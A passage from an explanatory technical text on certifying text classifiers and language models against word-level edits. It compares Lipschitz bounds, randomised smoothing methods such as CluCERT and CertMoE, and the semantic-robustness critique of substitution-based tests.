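LipsLev took about 0.01 seconds per AG News text, while the exhaustive check took 29 seconds for one edit and was too slow for two. To keep G at 1 or below, the researchers divide each layer by its own factor during training, which lowers accuracy. In a separate comparison on short film reviews, networks trained this way reached 63% to 67% accuracy, against 86% to 89% for ordinary training. However, LipsLev could certify none of the ordinary networks' answers.

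*Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a tutorial on such bounds, calls LipsLev a first step for text. LipsLev is hard to extend to transformers because standard attention has no finite G. Transformer tokenizers also merge characters into larger units, so one typing error can change several units.

An edit radius can include edits that change a text's meaning. For example, a single edit turns "now funny" into "not funny", and a good classifier should change its label. Perfect robustness to one edit is therefore not a sensible goal for every text.

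### Certificates from random samples

For large language models, researchers mostly use randomised smoothing, which certifies a vote over many altered copies of a text. One version keeps s of the n words at random and masks the rest. If an attacker changes d words, a random copy contains none of them with probability C(n − d, s)/C(n, s), where C(n, s) is the number of ways to choose s words from n. Such a copy is the same for both texts, so it gets the same label. The share of votes for any label can therefore change by at most

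Δ = 1 − C(n − d, s)/C(n, s).

Suppose a text has 10 words and each copy keeps two of them. Then Δ is 0.2 for one changed word and 0.38 for two. If 800 of 1,000 copies get the positive label, the true share of copies that would get it is at least about 0.77 with 95% confidence. One changed word can lower that bound to 0.57, which is still a majority, but two could lower it to 0.39, so the certificate covers only one changed word.

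The 95% confidence level means there is at most a 5% chance that an unlucky sample overestimates the true share and produces a false certificate. If the certificate is correct, the label stays the same for every text within the radius. A proof from a sound verifier has no sampling error, and it applies to the original classifier rather than a smoothed version of it.

Deleting words instead of masking them allows certificates for insertions and deletions, since texts of different lengths can have the same shortened copies. In *AdaptDel*, Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2025) adjust the deletion rate to the length of the text and report that the median number of texts covered by a certificate grew by up to 30 orders of magnitude. For a text with 200 positions and a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, allowing one more substitution multiplies the number of texts by up to six million, so a gain of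 30 orders of magnitude corresponds to only about five more edits.

Wang, Jin and colleagues (*CluCERT*, 2026) certified GPT-3.5 without access to its weights. They fill the masked positions in copies of each text with similar words, then discard copies whose meaning differs from that of the main group. With 1,000 copies per text and 95% confidence, the average radius was 1.58 words for short film reviews and 3.51 for AG News. But a language model first shortens each text to its most important words, and the radius counts changes to the shortened text. An attacker edits the full text, which could change which words the language model keeps.

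Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertMoE*, tested whether attacks could break such certificates on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks, called experts. They argue that existing methods are unreliable for these models because a small change to the text can activate different experts. CertMoE first certifies that the active experts stay within a chosen pool, then certifies the model restricted to that pool. The table shows CertMoE's effect on RanMASK, an earlier masking method, for 100 short reviews of films.

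| Model | Parameters | Certified by RanMASK | Of these, broken | Certified with CertMoE | Of these, broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 14.3 billion | 94% | 33% | 64% | 6% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 16.0 billion | 89% | 39% | 44% | 9% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 42.0 billion | 94% | 36% | 38% | 0% |

The certificates allowed a 10% chance of error, which doesn't account for failure rates above 30%. Changing experts may not be the whole explanation, because the masking argument works for any fixed function from texts to labels, even one that switches experts internally. A correction factor is a more likely source of error. The experiments masked only 20% of the words, so a changed word appears in about 80% of the copies and Δ is about 0.8. Even a unanimous vote could then fall to 0.2, so the bound without this factor would certify nothing.

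CluCERT and CertMoE multiply Δ by a factor between 0 and 1 that is meant to reflect how strongly the changed words affect the vote. At Δ = 0.8, a certificate is possible only if this factor is below about 0.63. Wang, Gao and colleagues follow earlier work in estimating the factor from samples, but a guarantee needs a value that holds for every text an attacker might write. CertMoE's lower failure rates are useful evidence, but its certificates depend on the same kind of estimate.

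### Is substitution the right test?

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, object that robustness to substitutions has little to do with understanding language. A classifier that is robust around "the movie was good" and handles "the film was nice" correctly may still misclassify "an enjoyable thriller". They also note that a vector that matches no word can prevent a proof for a much larger safe region, as in the example with 64 texts.

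They propose semantic robustness instead. A linguistic rule, such as negation, generates new texts with known labels, and the classifier should be nearly as accurate on these as on ordinary texts. Small networks with about 90% accuracy on film reviews scored only 38% to 56% on the researchers' sentences with negation, mixed sentiment or sarcasm. Training with interval bounds did not consistently improve accuracy. It raised convolutional networks' accuracy on negation from 38% to between 47% and 50%, but lowered fully connected networks' accuracy on mixed sentiment from 47% to below 30%. BERT scored between 70% and 85% without robust training.

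The experiment is weaker evidence against word lists than against tiny cubes. The robust networks were trained for ε = 0.001 and 0.01 in an embedding space about 3.17 wide, so the cubes probably contained few substitutes, if any. But the argument about paraphrases applies to word lists too, because replacing single words can't turn "the movie was good" into "an enjoyable thriller".

The main advantage of a list is that people can check it. In the example, a reader can look through 12 words, reject any that seem wrong, and know exactly which 64 texts the proof covers. Semantic robustness, by contrast, is an average over generated sentences, so a classifier can meet the standard and still fail on some of them. However, people can check a list only word by word, because nobody can read 10³¹ combinations, and substitutes that are harmless alone may change the meaning together.

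Word boxes can also cover some linguistic rules. One of La Malfa and Kwiatkowska's templates produces negative reviews of the form "It is false that this comedy movie is very good", with lists of alternatives for "false", "comedy", "very" and "good". A verifier could draw a box for each of these positions and try to prove that the classifier labels every sentence from the template as negative.
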